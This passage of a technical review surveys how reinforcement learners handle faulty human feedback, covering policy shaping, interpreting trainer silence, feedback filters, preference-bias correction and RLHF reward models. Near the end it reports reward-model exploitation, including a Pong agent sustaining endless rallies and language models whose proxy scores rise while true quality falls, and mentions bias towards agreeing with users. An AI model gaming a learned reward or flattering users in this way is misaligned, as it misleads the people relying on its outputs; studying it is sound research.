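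These alternatives might have done better with other settings, since the researchers had tuned them for perfect labels and didn't retune them when the labels got worse. The settings also caused problems in a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, where the alternatives had almost no effect because the human influence faded before the agent had learned much. Advise still helped there with the same value of C.

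The researchers also tested agents that assumed the wrong value of C. When 80 per cent of the labels were correct, an agent that assumed 55 per cent gained almost nothing from them, while one that assumed 100 per cent learned faster than one that assumed the true figure. Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate, but overestimating C can do harm, as overestimating the rationality coefficient β did. At C = 1, a single net label gives infinite odds, so no evidence from the environment can outweigh it. That did little harm in these games because the simulated teacher's errors were random and later labels soon corrected them.

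Researchers still build on the method. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts Advise to feedback from a crowd, and *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses policy shaping when people are unsure of the advice they give. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies policy shaping and COACH as guidance, separate from methods that change the reward.

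### One mistake counted three times

Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right action and that her feedback is wrong only because of noise in communicating it, such as a slip of the finger. Griffith and colleagues conclude that with enough labels, the agent would find the optimal action from the feedback alone. That conclusion doesn't hold if the trainer is wrong about the task.

Suppose a state has two actions, A and B, and B is the right one. The trainer mistakenly believes A is right and approves of it three times. At C = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds by 4, so the labels favour A by 64 to 1. The agent's own experience gives B a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. The combined odds are 64/19, about 3.4 to 1 in favour of A, so the agent takes the wrong action 77 per cent of the time.

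The three approvals all come from one belief, so the second and third add no evidence, but the calculation treats them as independent. If the agent counted them as a single label, the odds from feedback alone would be 4 to 1 for A. Combined with the agent's own experience, the odds would be 19 to 4 for B, and it would choose B 83 per cent of the time.

Evidence from the environment can still outweigh the labels later, but only if it grows faster than they do. Ten approvals give odds of about a million to one, and the trainer has many chances to add more because the agent keeps doing what she approves of. The agent also tries B less often, so it learns about B more slowly. A lower C only delays the problem. At C = 0.6, three approvals give odds of 3.4 to 1, but twenty give more than 3,000 to 1.

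*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) uses a version that does not assume a single right action. It applies the two-way formula to each action separately, so an action without labels gets 0.5. This limits the damage from generous trainers. Three approvals at C = 0.8 raise A to 0.985, and no number of approvals can raise it above 1, so A never gets more than twice the weight of an unlabelled B. In the example, the agent would still favour B by nearly 10 to 1 because of its experience. The method does not limit the damage from a trainer who repeatedly disapproves of the correct action. Three "wrong" labels on B reduce it to 0.015, which favours an unlabelled A by 32.5 to 1 and outweighs the 19 to 1 from experience.

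Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, saying that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. A NeurIPS referee raised a related case, in which someone teaches a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early labels guide exploration, and that what the agent has learned from the environment takes over once the labels stop. But labels in Advise don't expire, so if the trainer approves of an early step five times and then says nothing, the odds for that step stay at 1,024 to 1 until evidence from the environment outweighs them.

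### Twenty-six human teachers

Griffith and colleagues had tested Advise only with a simulated teacher. Cederborg and colleagues recruited 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The game paused after each move to give them time to judge it. The agent then played 1,000 games on the same board with the labels fixed and C set to 0.7. The researchers averaged its score over all the games.

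For comparison, they used a program (the "oracle") to label the same moves based on one policy that always won. It labelled moves that matched the policy as good and the others as bad.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
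| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Human labels improved the score twice as much as the oracle's on the first board and more than three times as much on the second, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse. This is evidence against assuming that human judgements are less useful than computed ones. The oracle was obviously biased, because it always labelled winning moves as bad when they belonged to a different winning policy. People may have avoided this bias by accepting several ways to win.

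The result doesn't show that the volunteers were unbiased, because nobody compared their labels with a list of all the good moves. The agent always eventually found an optimal policy on these boards, with or without help, so the experiment could measure how much the labels sped up learning but not whether a persistent human error would have spoiled the final policy in a harder game.

Tolerance of several solutions may not explain the advantage either. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) tested different ways of labelling with programs instead of people. One of their grids had two equally good routes to the goal, one of them lined with pits. The agent learned more slowly from a program that approved of both routes than from one that approved of only the safe route. Even with a program that steered it towards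 the pits, the agent's average reward was detectably below the optimum only until episode 109, compared with episode 177 when the program approved of both routes. Teaching a single route leaves the agent less to explore. Cederborg's volunteers may have helped by steering the agent towards policies that were easy to learn, but Sahni and colleagues point out that the original experiment wasn't designed to separate the two explanations.

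Sahni and colleagues also gave the agent separate probabilities for how often a trainer approves of right actions and of wrong ones. This suits generous trainers better than a single C. If a trainer approves of 90 per cent of right actions and 60 per cent of wrong ones, her approval favours an action by only 1.5 to 1, while her disapproval counts against it by 4 to 1.

### What silence means

The volunteers in the Pac-Man study did not label about 30 per cent of the moves. After they had labelled the recordings once, Cederborg and colleagues told half of them that the agent would take silence to mean "good" and the other half that it would mean "bad". Everyone then labelled mirror images of the same games. The first instruction reduced the value of the labels to about the oracle's level, and the second hardly changed it.

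The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. It learned fastest when it counted silence as approval, even with labels from people who had been told the opposite. This may be only because most of the recorded moves deserved approval, which is a simpler explanation than that people are silent when they are satisfied. The recorded moves were much better than random ones, and an agent that took every recorded move as good did better than one that took every move as bad.

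Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that silence has no fixed meaning because it depends on the trainer's style. Their model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action was right, and with probability μ⁻ if she thinks it was wrong. The probability of silence is therefore

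after a right action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A trainer who rewards most right actions and ignores most wrong ones might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. She is silent after 14 per cent of right actions and 86 per cent of wrong ones, so her silence is evidence that an action was wrong, by about 6 to 1. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the numbers are reversed and silence suggests the action was right. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is not evidence either way.

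The SABL algorithm uses this model with a trainer's style that the designer sets in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers the style. Once explicit rewards and punishments have made the correct action clear in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer was silent there after right and wrong actions, and use those rates to interpret her silence elsewhere. In practice, I-SABL alternates between estimating the style from its best guess at the policy and updating that guess based on the likely styles, until the guess stops changing.

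Loftin and colleagues simulated three kinds of trainer in a 15 × 15 grid where the agent had to identify the right policy among 192 candidates. The table shows the average number of steps the agent needed.

| Trainer's style | Agent knows the style | Agent infers it | Agent ignores silence | Agent assumes the opposite style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 65 | 69 | 153 | Usually failed |
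| Mostly punishes | 51 | 76 | 191 | Usually failed |
| Does both | 47 | 44 | 47 | Does not apply |

When the trainer favoured one kind of feedback, an agent that inferred her feedback style learned in about half the time, or less, of an agent that ignored her silence. When she used both kinds, inferring her style did no worse. An agent with a fixed but wrong assumption about her style did far worse than one that assumed nothing.

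Real trainers differed in style. In two studies, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats that appeared from 12 directions. They mostly gave rewards in 125 sessions, gave both rewards and punishments in 93, mostly gave punishments in six, and rarely gave either in three. Many of these volunteers were dog trainers, who often learn to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Paid workers recruited online used both rewards and punishments in about 85 per cent of their sessions with the dog.

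In the second volunteer study, where nearly everyone had some experience of training dogs, I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a version of SABL that ignored silence. In the first study, that version had succeeded in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that treated feedback as +1 and −1. Because it ignored silence, its advantage over them must have had another source. One difference is that Loftin and colleagues let SABL use only the last key press for each action, so trainers could correct a slip immediately, whereas the other two algorithms added up all the presses.

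The dog never had to plan ahead, and anyone could see which way it should run. Explicit labels were wrong only 8.5 per cent of the time among the volunteers and 3.4 per cent in one of the online studies. Those rates mostly reflect slips and bad timing, so they are a poor guide to how often people would be wrong in a task they don't fully understand.

The model also assumes that a trainer's style stays the same. One volunteer rewarded every correct move at first and only occasional ones later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. An agent that had learned to interpret silence as disapproval would then start to count the later silences against correct moves. Cobot's users also fell silent when they were satisfied. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept the same style in both halves of about 85 per cent of sessions, but the sessions were short.

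### Telling the agent what to do

A trainer who says "wrong" leaves the agent to find the right action by itself. If only one of four possible moves is right, "wrong" rules out one move, while "go left" identifies the right one. To compare critique with advice, Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, had 24 people each teach one agent by critique and another by advice. The agents had to find an injured person in a building with a radiation leak and bring him to the exit.

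The critique agent used policy shaping. The advice agent followed a spoken direction for several steps and remembered it for the states visited along the way. If the trainer later gave a different direction in one of those states, the agent replaced the old one. Both agents used the same learning algorithm wherever they had no human input.

People gave the two agents about the same number of instructions, but the advice agent earned more reward and needed less training time. Its trainers also found it less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their instructions. In a simulation, an agent that received advice 20 per cent of the time learned faster than a policy-shaping agent that received critiques 98 per cent of the time.

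Part of this advantage came from the design of the two agents. One piece of advice covered several steps, while a critique applied to one action in one state. The critique agent also had to judge from free speech whether a comment was positive, whereas the advice agent only had to recognise four words. Because the experiment compares two complete systems, it does not show how much better advice would be if critiques were as easy to interpret and applied as widely.

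The advice agent always put the trainer's instruction ahead of its own experience. If she sends it the wrong way, it will keep going that way in those states until she corrects herself, however much reward it loses. With Advise, rewards from the environment can eventually outweigh her mistake. Krening and Feigh defend their choice by arguing that people should be able to decide how an agent does its job. In one test, the agent followed advice to take a route that avoided the radiation but was two steps longer than the shortest one, earning 100 points instead of 102. Their position makes sense if the trainer's wishes define the task, rather than the environmental reward.

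Advice also requires more knowledge than critique does. A Wargus player may see at once that attacking a friendly unit was a mistake without knowing which enemy to attack instead.

### Design rules

When a task has a sound environmental reward, these studies support using critiques to choose actions and the reward to learn action values. The reward should also help determine how much the critiques count. Judah and colleagues did this by testing policies in the game, and Advise does it by comparing the strength of the two kinds of evidence. Testing policies can reveal that a user's labels are harmful even if they are all wrong in the same way, but it takes many trial runs. Advise needs fewer, but it relies on a value of C that may be wrong.

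Repeated labels for the same action in the same state should count for less than independent ones. None of the experiments tested this rule, which is based on the arithmetic and on Cederborg and colleagues' footnote. A simple way to apply it is to keep only the latest label, as Krening and Feigh's agent does with advice. A trainer can then undo a slip with one key press, and a false belief counts once however often she expresses it. However, the agent can no longer average out random errors.

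The interface should let people mark several actions as good and name the right action when they know it. The agent should learn what each trainer means by silence, and ignore silence until it has enough explicit feedback to tell.

Trainers also need to see that their feedback has an effect. Judah's users gave fewer labels when they had to wait, and Krening and Feigh report that people became more frustrated when an agent followed advice only some of the time. This need conflicts with letting the agent's experience in the environment override the trainer's feedback, because an agent that has correctly rejected a bad label seems to the trainer to be ignoring her. Judah and colleagues suggest letting the agent practise while the user is away and checks on it occasionally. That would remove the waiting, but the trainer could still return to find that the agent had not followed her feedback.

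## How can a system tell when human feedback is wrong?

A system can only find errors in feedback by comparing it with something else. Advise skips this step by assuming that every label is correct with the same fixed probability C. A single probability can't describe a trainer who misjudges one corner of a maze but is reliable everywhere else. Researchers have tried four comparisons.

| Feedback compared with | Can reveal | Can miss |
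|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the task | Praise for actions that lead to poor results | Anything the programmed reward leaves out |
| Other people's feedback | One person's slips and peculiarities | Errors that everyone shares |
| The same person's other answers | Guesses, and answers that depend on wording or order | A mistake she makes every time |
| A model of human error | The kinds of error in the model | Every other kind |

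### Checking feedback against outcomes

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, introduced REPaIR, a filter that revises feedback before a learning algorithm uses it. It requires a correct programmed reward, though the reward can be sparse. The filter works as follows:

1. During an episode, the agent records every state, action and piece of feedback.
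2. At the end, it adds up the episode's reward. For each action in each state, it keeps the highest total of any episode that included that action.
3. It rescales these best totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result x.
4. Its trust in the feedback is x if the critic approved of the action and 1 − x if the critic disapproved.
5. It keeps the feedback if trust is above an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is below a lower one, and otherwise ignores it.

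In the simulated test, the agent was given 16 objects and had to put four in one bin and two in another, then end the task. It earned 100 points for ending the task correctly, lost 10 for ending it wrongly, and lost 1 for every other action. A perfect episode scores 94, and putting all 16 objects in the bins before ending scores −26. Suppose the best totals on record run from −26 to 94. If the critic approves of ending the task with all 16 objects in the bins, x is 0, so the filter turns the approval into disapproval.

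The filter is much worse at judging actions that are merely wasteful. Taking a correctly placed object out again lowers the score by only two points, because the agent can put it back and still score 92. That gives x = 118/120, or about 0.98, so trust is about 0.02 if the critic rightly disapproves. The lower threshold was 0.05 for two of the three algorithms tested, so with those two the filter would turn correct disapproval into approval.

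Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used a program as the critic. It gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of the states and wrong feedback in the rest, so its errors were a bias tied to particular situations. They added REPaIR to three algorithms (control sharing, action biasing and policy shaping), with the trust parameter of each fixed at 0.8. They compared each filtered version with ten unfiltered versions of the same algorithm, each with a different trust setting. The table shows how many of the ten the filtered version significantly beat or lost to.

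| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Beat 7, lost to 2 | Beat 7, lost to 2 | Beat 5, lost to 4 |
| 20% | Beat 7, lost to 2 | Beat 7, lost to 1 | Beat 6, lost to 0 |
| 40% | Beat 8, lost to 0 | Beat 10, lost to 0 | Beat 10, lost to 0 |
| 60% | Beat 0, lost to 4 | Beat 3, lost to 4 | Beat 5, lost to 3 |
| 80% | Beat 0, lost to 4 | Beat 3, lost to 3 | Beat 5, lost to 2 |
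| 100% | Beat 3, lost to 5 | Beat 1, lost to 6 | Beat 6, lost to 3 |

REPaIR helped most when the critic was wrong in most states. With a better critic it still helped policy shaping, but it did little for the other two algorithms and often hurt them. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that it matched or improved performance at 83 per cent of feedback levels for control sharing. That figure is generous, since it includes the two levels at which the filtered version beat none of the ten settings and lost to four. REPaIR also didn't make a mostly wrong critic useful, since the filtered agents outperformed an agent with no critic only when at least 60 per cent of states had correct feedback (80 per cent for control sharing).

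The physical test used a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup on a 4 × 4 grid. The robot detected a successful grasp when the cup stopped its gripper from closing fully. A camera system gave the feedback instead of a person. It approved whenever the gripper seemed to move closer to the cup, but the gripper blocked the camera's view completely in a quarter of the positions and partly in another eighth. Over 40 episodes, policy shaping with REPaIR averaged 1,788 on a measure of total reward, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. With five runs per method, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

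All of this depends on the reward being right. In the workshop example, the programmed reward measures only speed, so the quicker but more dangerous route earns a high total reward. If a trainer objects to that route, REPaIR would treat her warning as a mistake and might reverse it.

### Asking more people

When nobody has written a reward function, a system can compare one person's feedback with another's. This requires several people to have judged the same item, and in many datasets they haven't. *Whose Gold?* (2026) set out to compare groups of annotators but could not use two well-known collections of human preferences. In one, no two people had rated the same item, and the other didn't record who gave each rating. A third collection, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons of language model answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1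 per cent of the comparisons.

Disagreement at that rate makes it hard to use one expert's feedback to correct another's. Two experts who disagree may want different things, or one may have made a mistake, and their answers alone don't show which. Raters who agree can also be wrong, since they may share a bias.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, worked out how much additional sources can help. Their agent learns over K episodes. In each episode it produces one run, a fixed reference policy produces another, and M sources each choose the better run. A source can be a person or an automated judge. An ideal rater would prefer the agent's run with probability p*ₖ, and source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. Shi and colleagues assume that the total deviation of each source from the ideal is at most ω:

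|p₁ᵐ − p*₁| + |p₂ᵐ − p*₂| + … + |p_Kᵐ − p*_K| ≤ ω

They measure performance by *regret*. For each episode, this is how much more often the ideal rater would prefer the best possible policy to the reference than she would prefer the agent's policy to it. The regret of a whole run is the sum over all K episodes. If the agent knows how its actions affect the environment, their algorithm keeps the regret to the order of

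√(K/M) + ω

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the reward. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms.

The first term comes from random variation in the answers and shrinks as sources are added. With 10,000 episodes, it is 50 for four sources and 10 for a hundred. The second term, ω, comes from systematic error and doesn't depend on M, the number of sources. If the sources deviate from the ideal by an average of 2 percentage points over the same 10,000 episodes, ω is 200. If they keep erring at the same rate, ω grows in proportion to K, the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode never falls to zero.

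The proof that this loss is unavoidable uses a simple case in which the agent has two actions. The ideal rater prefers one of them to the reference 52 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent of the time, but every source chooses at random. No source deviates by more than 0.02 per episode, so over 10,000 episodes each stays within ω = 200. Their answers contain no information about which action is better, however many such sources there are. If each action is equally likely to be the better one, the agent will on average choose the worse one half the time, and its expected regret is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 100.

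An agent can do worse than this if it pools all the answers and treats their errors as random. Shi and colleagues show that its regret can then grow like ω√K, which is 5,000 instead of about 50 when K = 10,000 and ω = 50. Their algorithm avoids this by comparing the reward functions that still fit the data and giving less weight to comparisons on which they disagree most, since a biased answer there could shift the estimate furthest. This limits the damage from wrong answers without identifying them. The designer must also supply an upper limit for ω, and the guarantee may fail if the true value is higher.

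### Asking the same person again

Another check is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of language model responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If a person has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability q, her two choices match with probability q² + (1 − q)². Ignoring ties, a match rate of 68 per cent gives q = 0.8, so even one person's choices are quite noisy. Weak preferences were less stable than strong ones, and the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better".

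*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes several checks for faulty feedback. Repeating a question later can expose people who answer without having an opinion. Rewording it without changing its meaning can expose preferences that people made up on the spot based on the wording. Changing the order of the options can expose people who pick whichever answer takes the least effort.

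When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise would have had little effect on the averages, so the inconsistent annotators must have leaned in particular directions. This doesn't prove that their ratings were wrong, since people who answer inconsistently may also have different values, and removing them would remove those values from the data.

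The repetition checks can't detect an error that a person makes every time. Someone who thinks "helpful" means "informative" will give the same answers next week, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that she would pass. The corridor trainer who is wrong about the way out of cell B would also pass.

### A different β for each answer

Psychologists have catalogued many errors that people make consistently, and a system can look for those. The standard comparison model has a single rationality coefficient β, which treats people as equally reliable on every question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own value:

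β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the estimated probability that the answer the person chose reflects a cognitive bias. β is 0.5 when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the values used for the larger dataset, β is 0.95 when D = 0.3 and 0.05 when D = 0.5.

One of their examples is a famous puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Under this method, a preference for the second answer gets a low β and hardly affects the reward model, while a preference for the first keeps a high β, even though the question tends to mislead people. Judging the answer as well as the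 question matters, because the method did no better than a fixed β when Horter and colleagues estimated only whether the question was likely to cause bias.

They tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known biases. For each question, they kept the correct answer and a typical biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They fitted a reward model to these preferences and trained a language model to score well on it. The table shows how often the language model then gave the correct answer.

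| β | CogBias (about 29,000 cases) | BRU (205 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |
| Fixed | About 1.7% | 9–10% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4 per cent of the CogBias questions correctly. Training with a fixed β therefore removed most of its ability to avoid these biases, while training with a varying β improved it. The results on BRU are less precise because the test set included only 21 BRU questions.

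The value of a fixed β made almost no difference, because any fixed β above zero leads the reward model to score the more popular answer higher. Varying β between votes can reverse this. If votes for the correct answer have a coefficient β_c and votes for the biased answer have β_b, each vote shifts the scores in proportion to its coefficient when the scores are equal. When the biased answer gets three votes for every one the correct answer gets, the correct answer still scores higher if β_c is more than three times β_b, as with values like 0.95 and 0.05.

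The information about which votes to discount comes from another language model, which judges which answer is biased, rather than from the feedback. For BRU this was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which picked out the biased answer in 98.0 per cent of pairs. For CogBias it was a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was right in 82.2 per cent. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which Mistral's judgements were mostly wrong, and reversed them. They also chose the values of θ and k for CogBias by how well they worked on validation questions with known answers. Horter and colleagues write that the system learned without "privileged information about the bias", but the labelled examples and known answers are such information.

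The results by type of bias confirm that the gain depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types in CogBias that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the trained model's score rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β baseline. For the four it identified with less than 55 per cent accuracy, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues didn't test a model trained directly on the judge's choices. That comparison would have been useful, because a judge that can identify the biased answer out of two has also identified the correct one.

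The method suits well-known fallacies, where logic or statistics gives a right answer. Correcting for a preference for long answers also requires someone to have already identified that bias. A judge with no information about the corridor would have no basis for questioning the trainer's praise for going left.

### Separating what people want from how they err

All these methods bring in something from outside the person's own feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system that wants to separate people's wishes from their mistakes has to do this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, the rule that turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. Giving feedback is behaviour too, so the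 argument applies to a trainer who praises "left" every time the robot is in cell B. Here are two explanations of what she does:

R(left) = 1, R(right) = 0, and she praises the action with the highest R → she praises left

R(left) = 0, R(right) = 1, and she praises the action with the lowest R → she praises left

In the first explanation she wants the robot to go left and makes no mistakes, so the robot should go left. In the second she wants it to go right but gets it backwards, as the confused corridor trainer does in this cell, so the robot should go right. More feedback can't settle which explanation is correct because both predict every key press. Watching her in other tasks doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner in any explanation of everything she does gives another explanation that fits equally well.

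A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, even though it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the planner, and reversing both adds only a few characters. Some explanations are even simpler than a realistic one, such as that the trainer wants nothing and happens to behave as she does, or that she wants whatever she does. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. This argument about length is plausible but not proven, though the result about reversal doesn't depend on it.

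Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can work out one another's wishes and mistakes because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. Most observers would assume the first explanation, but nothing in the call favors it over the second. They could learn more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, though they would still be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

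Despite the theorem, fairly modest assumptions may be enough to correct errors. REPaIR assumes that the programmed reward is right, and the method with a varying β assumes that people would rather be logical than follow their first impression. Ho and colleagues' inferring learner assumes that teachers approve of what they want. A designer has to choose such an assumption and can't tell from the feedback whether it is right.

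### Testing the person

An observer who can intervene has more information than one who only watches. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown probability of success. She learns from the results, but a bias may distort how she perceives them. The observer sees her choices but not the results.

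In one version, she perceives a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, she experiences a rate of

uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, true rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35 feel to her like 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. She therefore makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased user whose options really have the second set of rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell the two users apart from their choices alone, however many choices are observed. In their simulations, classifiers trained to distinguish the two were right 50 per cent of the time.

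The researchers then let the observer make an option fail on purpose. An unbiased user notices the failures and switches to something else. A user with confirmation bias keeps choosing the option, because the surer she is of it, the more likely she is to perceive a failure as a success. The two kinds of user became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds if the observer could also dictate their choices, and after 27 if it could only make freely chosen options fail. The second method caused an unbiased user an average of 9.6 failures, compared with 16.1 for the first.

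This test works only for biases that change how a user responds to failure. If she never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0) but overlooks some real successes, she and her unbiased counterpart react to the forced failures in the same way, so the observer cannot tell them apart. The test also relies on assumptions about how users learn. A real person might stick with a failing option out of habit, and the observer would mistake her habit for bias. Biechy and colleagues tested only simulated users and a language model, and they note that 16 failures in a row would drive most real users away. They also think systems should never fabricate outcomes, and recommend showing people real evidence that they can check.

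With the corridor trainer, a robot could do that without deceiving her. It could go left from cell B as she asks, let her see that it ends up against the wall, and watch what she does next. If she starts praising right, she was probably mistaken about the door. If she keeps praising left, she may want the robot at that end of the corridor, or she may not have changed her mind yet.

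## Do human ratings mislead language models in the same way?

When a robot walks into a corridor wall, its trainer can see the mistake. There is rarely such clear evidence when a language model explains a poem or advises on a quarrel, because no program computes whether the answer was good. For most conversation, developers therefore have people's ratings but no environmental reward to correct them. Raters' biases reach the trained model, and training can make them much stronger. The general lean towards praise that kept Knox and Stone's far-sighted robots from the water does little harm here, but preferences for particular features of an answer, such as agreement with the user, do cause damage.

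### Endless rallies in Pong

The method began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people pick the better of two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent maximised the predicted reward while people kept comparing new clips. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught one robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons.

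They then tested what happened when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

No person took part in this test, so a generous trainer could not have caused the behaviour, though it resembles a positive circuit. A program picked the better clip using the game's own score, so the labels were correct. The fault was in the reward model, which had learned from early play and captured only part of the true reward. Once the agent played differently, the model's predictions were a poor guide. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. The Pong result is therefore evidence against maximising a frozen reward model, but not evidence about human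 bias. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car agents also maximised frozen models, so part of their failure may have had the same cause.

### Preference training step by step

For a language model, developers usually start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Preference training then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Some public datasets use another language model as the rater.
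2. The developers fit a reward model r̂(x, y), which gives a score to answer y for prompt x, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices.
3. They adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

The third step maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − τ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved:

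KL = E[ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y|x) is the trained model's probability. Both averages are over the trained model's answers. KL is 0 if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model gives answers that the starting model would rarely give. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable as answers differ more from those, as in Pong.

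If training worked perfectly, the result would be

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/τ)

so each answer becomes more or less likely according to its score, and a small τ makes the change drastic. A simpler method, *best-of-N*, leaves the model as it is, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. This moves the output by KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

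Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can safely move a language model from its starting point. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

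The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first, then peaked and fell. This is *over-optimisation*. With d = √KL, the gain R in the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the small reward model and on its data. Under the formula for best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

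Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's. The KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

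Random error alone would not easily explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Selecting for a high score from the small model would then raise the gold score, on average, by half a point for every point gained, so the gold score would not fall. The errors must therefore have had some other form, such as the small model overrating a feature that becomes common only under heavy optimisation.

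The large model always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better, so its labels contained no mistakes. The experiment shows how much a reward model can differ from its raters, but it cannot show how inaccurate raters are.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

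√min(ln M, K)

Moving beyond about ln M brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Adding data improves results very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted closely, although plain ln M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

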